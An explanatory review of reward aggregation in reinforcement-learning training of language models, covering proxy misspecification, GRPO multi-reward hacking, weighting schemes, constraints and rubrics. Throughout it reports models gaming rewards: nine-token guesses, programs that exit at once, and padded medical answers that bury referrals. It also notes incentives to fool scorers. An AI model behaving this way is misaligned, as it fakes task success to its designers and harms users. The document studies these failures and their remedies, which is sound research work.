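*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with several attributes that people value, but the proxy reward includes only some of them. People always prefer more of each attribute, but all the attributes draw on the same limited resources. If optimising the proxy leads to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level in that state. If one were any higher, the AI could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an included attribute and get a higher score.

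Suppose two attributes share a budget, so s₁ + s₂ can't exceed 0. People value the result at −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂), so each further unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before. The proxy counts only s₁.

| s₁ (counted) | s₂ (omitted) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | −2 | −7.5 |
| 4 | −4 | −54.6 |

The true value rises until the two attributes are equal, then falls without limit as the proxy keeps rising. The damage depends on how low the omitted attribute, s₂, can go. If s₂ could not fall below −1, optimisation would end with a true value of −3.1, which is better than the −7.5 at the start.

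Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the general condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy does unlimited harm. For every level of value u, the possible states worth at least u must form a closed and bounded set, so that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually brings the value below u, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Diminishing returns, as in the example, are one way to get such a set. If people valued the result at s₁ + s₂ instead, the AI could shift resources forever without doing harm.

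The theorem assumes that the proxy rises whenever any counted attribute rises. This is true of a soft minimum and of a sum with positive weights, but a minimum rises only when the lowest attribute does. The same reasoning still works for a minimum, though the paper doesn't make this argument, because the AI can take resources from the omitted attribute and use them to raise all the counted ones together. So none of these rules protects a goal that the designers left out. Similarly, neither an average nor a minimum helped in Armstrong's example, where all the candidate rewards ignore happiness.

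The paper's remedies address the omission of attributes from the proxy. If the AI can hold every omitted attribute constant, a proxy that values the counted attributes correctly rises only when the true value does. People can also revise the proxy as the world changes. This is useless if they plan for the worst possible AI, because such an AI could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one. The maximin choice is then to switch it off at once. If the AI wastes no resources, people can keep rewarding whichever attributes currently give the most value per unit of resource. In the example, they would reward s₁ until it reached 0 and then stop.

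### How a small advantage becomes a takeover

A weighted sum can also fail when every goal has a reward and every reward is accurate. The evidence for this comes mainly from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that dates from 2024. For each prompt, GRPO draws a group of n responses and gives each one an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s

Here rᵢ is the response's reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the responses score the same, the group has no effect on training. Designers with several rewards usually add them and then standardise the total.

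Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, study a primary reward, such as correctness, alongside an auxiliary one, such as brevity. Both are either 0 or 1. The policy in their model can do nothing useful, take the easy route to the auxiliary reward, or attempt the task, with these chances of each result:

| Behaviour | Both rewards | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
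| Nothing useful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Easy route | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Attempt the task | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

A high η means that the two goals are easy to reach together, and a high ρ means that the task itself is easy.

Their theorem covers any rule f(primary, auxiliary) that treats the two rewards alike, never falls when a reward rises, and pays more for one success than for none. If η and ρ are below 1, GRPO's average update drives the probability of the easy route to 1 from any starting policy. The easy route's lead in expected reward is

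(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and an equal-weight average, one success alone gives a reward of 0.5. The easy route averages 0.55 and an attempt at the task averages 0.505, so the easy route leads by 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045.

This small lead is enough because it never goes away. Even when the policy attempts the task almost every time, an occasional easy response tends to beat the group's average, so training makes such responses more common. Li and colleagues began with a 45% chance of an attempt and a 5% chance of the easy route. Attempts became more common at first, but after about 10,000 updates the easy route's probability had passed 99%. Under a true reward that weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the final policy earns 0.19, whereas attempting the task every time would earn 0.83.

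The size of the lead affects how long the takeover takes. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the takeover took a million updates from one starting policy, so a real run could end long before the takeover that the theorem predicts.

Whether the takeover counts as reward hacking depends on what the designers want. If the true reward gives the two successes weights w_P and w_A, attempting the task is better than taking the easy route by (1 − η)(ρw_P − w_A). This is negative when the true weights are equal, so the easy route is then the right choice. The takeover is a failure if the designers care more about correctness but use a rule that rewards both successes equally. They would naturally try a smaller weight on the auxiliary reward.

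### Why a small weight may not help

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a short one earns w. In a group of eight, one response is short and wrong, and the other seven earn nothing. The group's mean is w/8 and its standard deviation is w√7/8, so the short response has an advantage of

(w − w/8)/(w√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

The weight cancels out, so a short wrong answer gets the same boost at w = 0.001 as at w = 1. This is also the boost that a lone correct answer would get in a group of failures.

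Groups without a correct answer are common when the problems are hard. Before training, the smallest model in Li and colleagues' experiments solved 6.8% of the test problems per attempt. If all the problems were equally hard for it, 57% of groups of eight attempts would contain no correct answer, and any variation in difficulty raises that share.

Li and colleagues calculated how large the auxiliary weight can be, as a fraction of the primary weight, before training favors the easy route. They assumed groups of eight and no chance of earning both rewards at once. Their comparison includes Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

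| ρ | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, starting with mostly attempts | GRPO, starting with mostly easy responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

The 0 means that even a weight of 0.001 failed. On easy tasks, GRPO tolerates larger auxiliary weights than Dr. GRPO, but on hard tasks its tolerance can fall to zero. Because a training set contains both easy and hard prompts, a single weight has to work for both.

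Under Dr. GRPO, the lone short response has an advantage of 7w/8, so reducing the weight reduces the pull towards short answers. This might be a simple remedy, but Li and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, so their experiments don't show whether a small weight would have worked.

### Tests on mathematics and programs

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems. They combined a reward for correctness with a reward for responses under 200 tokens in some runs and with a reward for negative final answers in others. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so the reward for negative answers simulates a faulty grader.

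Besides fixed weights and the minimum, they tried a Lagrangian rule, a form of constrained training that adjusts the auxiliary weight automatically. They also tried the method from *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025), which standardises each reward separately before adding them. Their own proposal is a gate that pays for the auxiliary reward only when the answer is correct. The table gives the percentage of test problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct:

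| Rule | Brief, 1.7B | Negative, 1.7B | Brief, 4B | Negative, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Equal weights | 13.8 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 61.6 |
| Minimum | 14.2 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 5.1 |
| Lagrangian | 14.0 | 3.5 | 22.2 | 4.0 |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 2.1 |
| Gate | 45.3 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 63.2 |

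With equal weights and the brevity reward, both models learned to write only a guess, about nine tokens long. For example, when asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, the smaller model just answered 1, but the correct answer is 4. With the reward for negative answers, nearly every final answer became negative.

The larger model's guesses still did better than its untrained responses, which averaged 497 tokens under a limit of 512, so many probably ran out of space. With guessing, 20.7% of the larger model's responses were both correct and short, compared with 11.8% after training on correctness alone, so designers with no use for a long answer would prefer the model that guesses.

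Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 prevented the takeover in only one of the four cases. When Li and colleagues varied the auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model with the negative-answer reward, every run ended with almost all answers negative and 2–3% of responses correct. Smaller weights only delayed this. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 to the equal sum didn't prevent the takeover either, and a penalty of 1 stopped nearly all learning. A log-sigmoid transform, which levels off at high scores, failed in the same way as the sum. When both rewards are 0 or 1, the two give the same GRPO advantages.

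The theorem doesn't cover the minimum, because under the minimum, meeting one objective gives no more reward than meeting none. A correct answer that is too long gets no reward, just like a short wrong answer, while a short guess that happens to be right gets the full reward. On the larger model, the guesses were correct and short 20.5% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the model trained with the gate. Training with the minimum had therefore stopped at a policy that was inferior even by the minimum's own standard, probably because it gave no reward for first learning to solve problems at length.

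With the negative-answer reward, the minimum can give a reward only on the 5% of problems that have a negative answer. The smaller model learned from those but ended well behind the one trained on correctness alone. The larger model gave negative answers 76% of the time, and almost all of them were wrong.

On programming tasks, a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests, and it earned the auxiliary reward if it finished in under 60 milliseconds or, in other training runs, under 3. No correct program was fast enough to earn the 3-millisecond reward. Before training, the smaller model solved 17.6% of the problems within four attempts. Training with equal weights lowered this to 9.6% with the 60-millisecond reward and to zero with the 3-millisecond reward, where the model wrote programs that exited immediately. Training with the gate raised it to 35.5% and 33.5%, respectively, slightly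 above the 32.5% from training on correctness alone. Li and colleagues didn't test the minimum or unequal weights on programming tasks.

Models that were stronger before training coped better with the brevity reward. Two Llama models could solve about half of their training-level problems before training. With equal weights, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to reason within the token limit and kept its accuracy between 55% and 62%. This was close to the gate's 62.7% but below the 76.6% from training on correctness alone. But with the negative-answer reward, both Llama models collapsed under every rule except the gate. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with equal weights and that reward matched the correctness-only run for most of its training, then fell to 4.4%.

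### Paying for extras only when the answer is correct

Li and colleagues call their method trust-anchored gating. With primary reward R_P and auxiliary reward R_A, it uses

R_P(1 + λR_A)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. A model can therefore learn to be correct first and brief later. In the three-behaviour model, GRPO with this reward converges on attempting the task from any starting policy, for any positive λ, as long as ρ is above 0 and η is below 1. The choice of λ mattered little in practice. With the brevity reward, the smaller model's accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% as λ varied sixteenfold, compared with 31% when the reward was for correctness alone.

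Designers who don't know which reward to treat as primary can train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then pick the reward whose copy has moved least from the original, measured by KL divergence per token. The idea is that a reward with an easy exploit pulls the model towards outputs it almost never produced before. On the Qwen models, the copies trained on auxiliary rewards moved between 2.8 and 23 times as far as those trained on correctness, so this procedure selected correctness every time.

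The direction of the divergence affects which reward the procedure selects. These figures average over the trained copy's outputs, which include the new shortcut. Averaging over the original model's outputs instead would have selected brevity as the primary reward in one case, because the original model hardly ever wrote a nine-token guess. Even in the right direction, the procedure selects a reward that the model already earns on every response, however trivial, because GRPO has nothing to learn from that reward and the copy doesn't change.

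The gate shortened the two Qwen models' responses by 33% and 44%, but the share of problems they solved within four attempts was 3 to 5 percentage points lower than with correctness alone. It also didn't limit short responses to correct answers. On the smaller model, 39% of all responses were short and wrong, up from 7% with correctness alone, presumably because the model learned to write briefly even on problems it couldn't solve.

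All the auxiliary rewards in these experiments were synthetic, and some were deliberately bad. The experiments show that a takeover can happen, but they are weaker evidence of how often it happens with the rewards that developers choose. The gate also needs a single primary objective, so it doesn't help when two goals matter equally.

### Weights that change during training

A similar takeover happened with more ordinary rewards. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 because the format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883.

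The length reward in this experiment gave full marks to any answer of up to 2,800 tokens, so it didn't favour very short ones. It fell to zero at 3,000 tokens, where generation stopped. But a solution that reaches the limit has no properly formatted answer, so it scores 0 on all three rewards, while a short, well-formatted wrong answer scores 2 in total. If only 60% of serious attempts finish before the limit, they average at most 1.8, even if every finished answer is correct.

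Yuan and colleagues respond by updating the weights as training proceeds. They keep running estimates of each reward's mean μᵢ, standard deviation σᵢ and latest change Δᵢ, and compute a priority:

Uᵢ = softplus(k_s(μ̄ − μᵢ)) · (1 + λσᵢ/(μᵢ + ε)) · softplus(−k_pΔᵢ)

Here μ̄ is the average of the means, softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z) is smooth and always positive, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and k_s, λ and k_p set the strength of each factor. The three factors give higher priority to rewards that are behind the others, unstable, or no longer improving. The weights are the priorities rescaled to average 1.

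Suppose accuracy averages 0.1, the format and length rewards each average 0.95, each reward is either 0 or 1 for a given response, and none of the averages is changing. With the settings used for mathematics, accuracy gets a weight of 2.87 and each of the others gets 0.07. A well-formatted wrong answer of acceptable length then earns only 0.13.

These results are for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100. GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation) standardises each reward within the group, adds the standardised rewards and then standardises the total.

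| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| GRPO, weights 1.5, 0.75, 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 74.9 |
| GDPO, adaptive weights | 57.2 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 63.1 |

Adaptive weights gave the highest accuracy but a lower overall mean than equal weights. Designers who value the three goals equally would be better off with equal weights. For designers who mainly want correct answers, the most important result is that training with equal weights left the model 18 points less accurate than it was before training.

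The gain over the untrained model is less certain than the gain over equal weights. Each result comes from a single run, and the published settings scored highest of all the settings Yuan and colleagues tried on the same benchmarks. Other settings gave accuracies as low as 54.5, slightly below the untrained model's but far above the 37.5 from equal weights.

Under GRPO, adaptive weights, like fixed ones, provide no training signal for correctness in a group with no correct answer. Raising the weight on correctness changes nothing in such a group, and shrinking the format and length weights by the same factor cancels out in the standardisation. The method may have worked well here because the model could already solve over half of the test problems, so many groups contained a correct answer. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base solved only 8.5% of them before training and 18.6% after training with adaptive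 weights, compared with 15.9% with equal weights.

The method also improved answers to questions that require cited sources. With equal weights, a model could cite the right document and describe it fluently without answering the question. Adaptive weights raised the average of correctness and citation quality from 51.0 to 59.1 on Qwen3-4B and from 59.2 to 75.6 on Llama-3.1-8B. In open-ended conversation, where scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence tended to rise together, the gains were under 1 point.

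### Standardising each reward separately

One reward can dominate a sum simply because its scores vary more. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √26, about 5.1. The total then has a correlation of 0.20 (1/5.1) with the first reward and 0.98 (5/5.1) with the second. Training with GRPO on this total would mostly optimize the second reward.

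MO-GRPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding:

Aᵢ = Σₖ (rᵢₖ − r̄ₖ)/sₖ

where k runs over the rewards. In the example, both correlations become 1/√2, or 0.71. Changing the units or the offset of a reward no longer has any effect, so designers don't need to adjust the scales by hand.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model eventually returned simplified English instead of Japanese, which scored 0.99 for readability in one example. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, preferred this model's output to the untrained model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the model trained with MO-GRPO. MO-GRPO also had the highest win rate in the other four combinations of model and target language, including those with Chinese as the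 target.

These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, in which MO-GRPO collapsed about as badly as the equal sum on mathematics and scored below the untrained models on every programming test. GDPO's results were in between in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. It recovered 15 of the 18 points of accuracy that GRPO lost with equal weights, but the model was still slightly less accurate than before training.

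A likely explanation is that standardising each reward separately corrects for differences in scale, whereas Li and colleagues' rewards are both 0 or 1 and differ in difficulty. Standardising can even help an easy reward take over, because dividing by the standard deviation makes a rare success count for more, and a shortcut is rare when it first appears. Suppose a group of eight contains four correct long answers, one short wrong answer and three that are neither correct nor short. With an equal sum, GRPO gives each of the first five an advantage of 0.77. MO-GRPO gives each correct answer 0.62 and the short wrong answer 1.65.

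Standardising each reward separately can keep the policy on the task under some conditions in Li and colleagues' model. With ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, ordinary GRPO always ends on the easy route. MO-GRPO can keep the policy on the task if the chance of earning both rewards is above 0.18 and the policy attempts the task often enough at the start. A good translation can be both accurate and readable, which may be another reason MO-GRPO worked on translation.

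## Soft minimums, thresholds, constraints and rubrics for combining objectives

Standardising each reward changes how much it counts in a sum, but a high score on one objective can still make up for a low score on another. Several rules limit how much it can do so. The mildest ones transform each score before summing, so that points above a certain level add less and less.

### The log-sigmoid rule

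Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive one such transform from a definition of success. For each objective they choose a benchmark response, and they call an output good if people would prefer it to the benchmark. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an output with score r is good with probability σ(r − b), where b is the benchmark's score. The policy they want is the reference policy with good outputs made more likely:

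π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/λ)

Since training on a reward u with a KL penalty favours outputs in proportion to π_ref(y|x) · exp(u/λ), the two match if u is the logarithm of the probability that the output is good. With several objectives, an output has to be good on all of them. If the judgements on a given output are independent, their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add up:

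u = log σ(r₁ − b₁) + … + log σ(rₖ − bₖ)

Suppose one output scores 4 points above the benchmark on helpfulness and 2 below it on harmlessness, while another scores 1 above on both. Both outputs' scores add up to 2. After the transform, the first output totals −0.02 − 2.13 = −2.15 and the second totals −0.31 − 0.31 = −0.63 (after rounding). These totals correspond to a 12% chance of being good on both objectives for the first output and 53% for the second.

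A small improvement at a distance z above the benchmark is worth 1 − σ(z) per point, which is 0.88 at z = −2, 0.5 at the benchmark and 0.02 at z = 4. Wang and colleagues give the example of two responses that people would prefer to the benchmark 99% and 99.9% of the time. With λ = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the second response's probability by 10 relative to the first, while training on the transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01. A learned reward model probably can't tell two such responses apart, so training on the raw scores produces a large shift for little reason.

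Subtracting the benchmark's score also cancels the arbitrary constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves in the scores for each prompt. Wang and colleagues found that applying the log-sigmoid without a benchmark did worse than using the raw scores, and that subtracting the benchmark's score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference.

The benchmark has to be a level that the policy can reach but often doesn't. If both benchmarks in the example were 10 points higher, the two outputs would total −18.0025 and −18.0002, which is almost a tie again. If both were 10 points lower, the totals would lie within 0.0004 of zero, and training would barely distinguish between the outputs. For helpfulness alone, Wang and colleagues used the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they used refusals such as "I can't answer that".

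The independence assumption fails if two scorers measure nearly the same thing. If both give an output a 50% chance of being good and always agree, the true chance of passing both is 50%, but the rule multiplies the two and gets 25%. Adding near-duplicate rewards therefore gives their shared quality extra weight.

Wang and colleagues tested the transformed sum with two reward models of 220 million parameters, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and a small version of PaLM 2 as the policy. They compared it with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards. A response won if a larger reward model scored it above the starting policy's median on both objectives. The transformed sum won more often at every KL divergence. Far from the starting policy, the raw sum's win rate fell and the gap became very large. The transformed sum also did better under best-of-n with up to 191 responses.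 There was little reward hacking to prevent in that setting, so part of the gain came from better balance between the objectives.

In tests with a single reward, the transform reduced the tendency, encouraged by raw scores, to answer in lists and to tell people to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so it could have missed errors that came from those data. A prompted PaLM 2 model also judged the single-reward tests and agreed with the larger reward model, but the published results for the combined objectives rely on that reward model.

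### Exponential penalties for low scores

Other transforms penalise low scores far more steeply. *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) compares several. The simplest sums 1 − e^(−x) over the objectives' scores x. It ranks individual outcomes exactly as a soft minimum with β = 1 does, since both depend only on the sum of the e^(−x) terms. Each term levels off at 1, so an agent has almost no reason to improve an objective that already scores well.

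To keep some interest in gains, Smith and colleagues proposed split-function exp-log loss aversion, or SFELLA:

f(x) = log(1 + x) if x > 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

The table applies each rule to the two outputs from the previous example. The last two columns show the balanced output (1, 1) with a 10-point error added to one of its scores.

| Rule | (4, −2) | (1, 1) | One score 10 too high | One score 10 too low |
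|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 12 | −8 |
| Log-sigmoid | −2.15 | −0.63 | −0.31 | −9.31 |
| Exponential | −5.41 | 1.26 | 1.63 | −8,101 |
| SFELLA | −4.78 | 1.39 | 3.18 | −8,101 |

Every transform gives the balanced output a higher reward than the unbalanced one. Each also shrinks the reward gained from an inflated score on an already acceptable output, which falls from 10 points under the sum to 0.3 under the log-sigmoid. A wrongly low score lowers the reward about as much under the log-sigmoid as under the sum. Under the exponential rules, it lowers the reward so much that no achievable gain elsewhere could make up for it, and training would avoid the output completely.

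Overrating can still do great damage when it hides a failure. Suppose an output's true scores are 1 and −9, but the second scorer gives it a 1. This error raises the combined reward by 10 under the sum, 8.7 under the log-sigmoid and more than 8,000 under the exponential. A policy trained with a steep penalty therefore gains most by getting the scorer to overrate whichever objective it is failing.

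The units of the scores also affect the ranking. The exponential rule ranks (1, 1) above (3, −0.5), by 1.26 to 0.30. If the designers divide every score by 100, the function is almost linear over their range, and the rule ranks the second output higher, by 0.025 to 0.020. Smith and colleagues included a scaling factor for each objective in their formula but left it at 1.

### Thresholds in a fixed order

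A lexicographic rule ranks the objectives, compares outputs on the first, and uses the second only to break ties. Continuous scores almost never tie, so in practice the second objective has no influence, and noise in the first score decides between outputs that are really equal. Adding a threshold θ and comparing outputs on min(r₁, θ) first fixes this, because all outputs that reach the threshold tie on the first objective and the second then decides between them.

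Suppose the first objective is safety, with a threshold of 0, and the second is usefulness. Output P scores 3 on safety and 1 on usefulness, Q scores 0.5 and 2, and S scores −0.1 and 100. A strict lexicographic rule chooses P. The threshold rule chooses Q and would reject S however useful it was. But if the safety scorer overrates S by 0.1, S reaches the threshold and wins. If the scorer underrates Q by 0.6, Q falls below the threshold and P wins. Small errors near the threshold can change the outcome, while much larger errors have no effect if the score stays well above it.

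Smith and colleagues compared their smooth functions with a threshold rule in small simulated worlds. In one, BreakableBottles, an agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop and break one when it is holding two. The agent earns one reward for deliveries and another for keeping the floor clear, and the researchers judged it by a true reward that also subtracts 50 for each bottle left on the floor. Over 5,000 practice episodes, the agent learned faster with SFELLA than with the threshold rule, although it eventually performed equally well with both. With the threshold rule, it sometimes stalled early on. While it was still choosing many actions at random, any attempt to finish the task carried a high risk of breaking a bottle, and the threshold gave it no reason to make progress until that risk fell.

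The researchers had expected smooth functions to cope better with changes in reward scale, but the results were mixed. When they multiplied the safety reward by factors from 0.01 to 100 in four worlds, SFELLA beat the threshold rule in 5 of the 16 cases and lost in 2. It also did badly in a box-pushing puzzle at the original scale.

A further test, in which an agent had to balance food, drink and gold, showed the effect of using a logarithm for positive scores. When gold was worth 16 times as much per visit as food, the SFELLA agent spent 258 of 5,000 steps collecting gold, compared with 40 for an agent using the exponential rule. The SFELLA agent ended up with only slightly less food and drink.

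### Stopping a reward at the point where it misleads

A threshold can also act as a ceiling. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) train the policy to bring each reward to its "proxy point" and keep it there. Beyond that point, increasing the reward lowers the true reward.

Their test used GPT-2 as the policy and transcripts of everyday conversations as prompts. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely a reply's wording matched that of the reply in the transcript. The other measured whether the two replies had the same purpose, such as asking a question or giving information. They used an average of other measures of wording and variety as the true reward.

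To find the proxy points, Moskovitz and colleagues first trained policies on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and noted the value of that reward at which the true reward peaked. This method ignores how the rewards interact, since raising one can also raise the other. So they fitted a surface that predicts the true reward from both scores together and found its highest point. The two scores at that point differed from the separate peaks and gave better results when used as training targets.

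The training objective is to stay as close as possible to the reference policy while bringing each average reward vᵢ to its target θᵢ. The Lagrangian turns this into a sum with adjustable weights, called multipliers:

L = −KL(π‖π_ref) + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + … + μₖ(vₖ − θₖ)

The policy's updates raise L, and the multipliers' updates lower it. With step size a, each multiplier changes as follows:

μᵢ ← μᵢ + a(θᵢ − vᵢ)

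Suppose a target is 0.50 and a is 1. If the average reward is 0.40, the multiplier rises by 0.10 and training puts more weight on that reward. If the average is 0.55, the multiplier falls by 0.05. The multiplier can become negative, and training then pushes the reward back down. Moskovitz and colleagues passed the multipliers through a function that keeps them between −1 and 1, because unrestricted multipliers made training unstable.

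They also tried a looser version in which each reward only has to reach its target. The multiplier then cannot fall below zero and become a penalty, so a reward can drift above its proxy point while training improves the others, as happened to the purpose reward. Both versions beat PPO with fixed weights, and the strict version did slightly better than the looser one. The comparison was fair in its tuning, since Moskovitz and colleagues gave PPO ten runs to find its best weights, the same number they used to find the proxy points. The strict version also stayed more stable when trained for three times as long. A third version maximised the usual weighted sum with a ceiling on each reward, and did less well, probably because maximising the sum conflicts with keeping each reward under its ceiling.

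The targets need to be fairly accurate. With targets 10% too low, the true reward rose faster at first but levelled off lower. With targets 10% too high, training neglected the KL divergence and over-optimised the rewards.

Finding the targets requires some access to the true reward, which designers lack. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reused the method with one learned reward model, treated a gold model as the true reward, and took the most cautious proxy point from several runs. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the computation needed by adjusting the targets during a single run of twice the usual length. Their search tries nearby targets and moves towards the better ones, but it sometimes settled on a local peak. They warn that the range of workable targets was small, so the search may have started near a good answer.

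For a simplified version of the problem, this kind of training guarantees that the average of all the policies it produces approaches the solution. But the last policy, which is the one the designers would use, can keep oscillating around the solution. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) seeks a guarantee for the last policy when one reward is primary and the others have minimum levels.

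A constant error in one of the scorers does no harm here, because it moves the proxy point by the same amount. Errors that change after the designers have set the targets are more serious. If a scorer starts to overrate everything, the policy reaches its target early and stops improving sooner than it should. If the scorer starts to underrate everything, the multiplier keeps rising and pushes the policy past the point where the reward is useful.

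Raising the probability of rare overrated outputs takes as little KL divergence as it does under an ordinary KL penalty. Suppose scores under the reference policy are normal with variance 1 and the target is 0.5 above their average. Shifting the whole distribution up by 0.5 requires a KL divergence of 0.125. Raising the probability of an output that scores 50 points above average from one in a million to 1% reaches the same target with a divergence of 0.08. The ceiling limits how often the policy produces such an output but doesn't remove the incentive to produce it.

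Like the lowest average, these constraints apply to the policy's output as a whole, so a policy can meet the targets for both correctness and brevity by mixing long correct answers with short wrong ones. The Lagrangian rule was among the rules that failed in Li and colleagues' experiments.

### Adding up a rubric

Rubrics score each response separately, often against dozens of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, a language model judges each criterion on its own, and the reward is the weight of the criteria the response meets as a fraction of the total weight. In implicit aggregation, the model sees the whole list and returns a single score. Designers can set and check the trade-offs between criteria when aggregation is explicit, but implicit aggregation leaves them to the model, so they may vary from one prompt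 to the next.

Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for telling the user to seek emergency care and 1 point for each of ten useful details. Response A gives the emergency advice and three details. Response B gives all ten details but no emergency advice. Designers could use the weighted sum or one of three stricter rules. They could cap the credit for details at 4 points, so that it saturates. They could treat omitting the emergency advice as a veto, so that a response without it gets no reward. Or they could put the emergency advice and A's three details in one group and the other seven details in another, and give credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it.

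The last two columns show what happens if the judge overlooks the advice in A, or wrongly finds it in B.

| Rule | A | B | A, advice overlooked | B, advice wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Cap on details | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Veto | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Two groups | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 | 1.00 |

The weighted sum prefers B, and each of the stricter rules prefers A. But false credit for the advice raises B's reward by 0.33 under the sum, 0.56 under the cap, 0.53 under the groups and 1.00 under the veto. The stricter rules thus reduce the gain from collecting minor points, but they also make fooling the judge about the main one more rewarding.

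Wrong rejections do more harm in larger groups of criteria, just as they do in longer solutions under a minimum over steps. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of missing each criterion that a response meets, it will wrongly fail 23% of responses that meet every criterion in a group of five, and 79% in a group of thirty.

Rubrics can also penalize things a response should avoid. One common formula subtracts penalties from the total and replaces negative results with 0, so a response that earns 3 points and incurs 5 points of penalties scores the same as one that earns 3 and incurs 50. Another formula gives credit for every penalty avoided. If desired features are worth 10 points and avoided faults are worth 5, an empty response would score 5 out of 15, or 0.33.

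Li and colleagues mention a 2026 method that drops criteria at random during training. Its effect depends on how the criteria are combined. If the reward is an equally weighted average of a fixed number of retained criteria, each criterion still counts equally over many draws, so dropping adds noise without changing the average reward. If the rule requires every criterion to hold and each is dropped independently 20% of the time, a response that fails one criterion passes 20% of the time, and a response that fails two passes 4% of the time. Dropping therefore turns a strict requirement into a graded one. It also prevents the policy from relying on any particular criterion being applied.

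### Higher scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with GRPO, using a weighted sum of rubric scores as the reward. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with a rubric for each one, the share of rubric points earned rose from 26.6 to 32.1. The paper also scored the answers for what it calls appropriateness, using separate criteria that physicians wrote and training never used. These criteria cover whether a response gets the important decision right, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly. Appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

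The trained model wrote four times as much as before. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including the one against burying the referral in text.

Length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness, because cutting the answers by 42% didn't change it. The training data don't explain the fall either. A model trained on example answers from the same source, with supervised learning only, scored higher on appropriateness than the untrained model and reached 35.1 on HealthBench. Raising the KL penalty restored appropriateness only when the penalty was high enough to stop learning.

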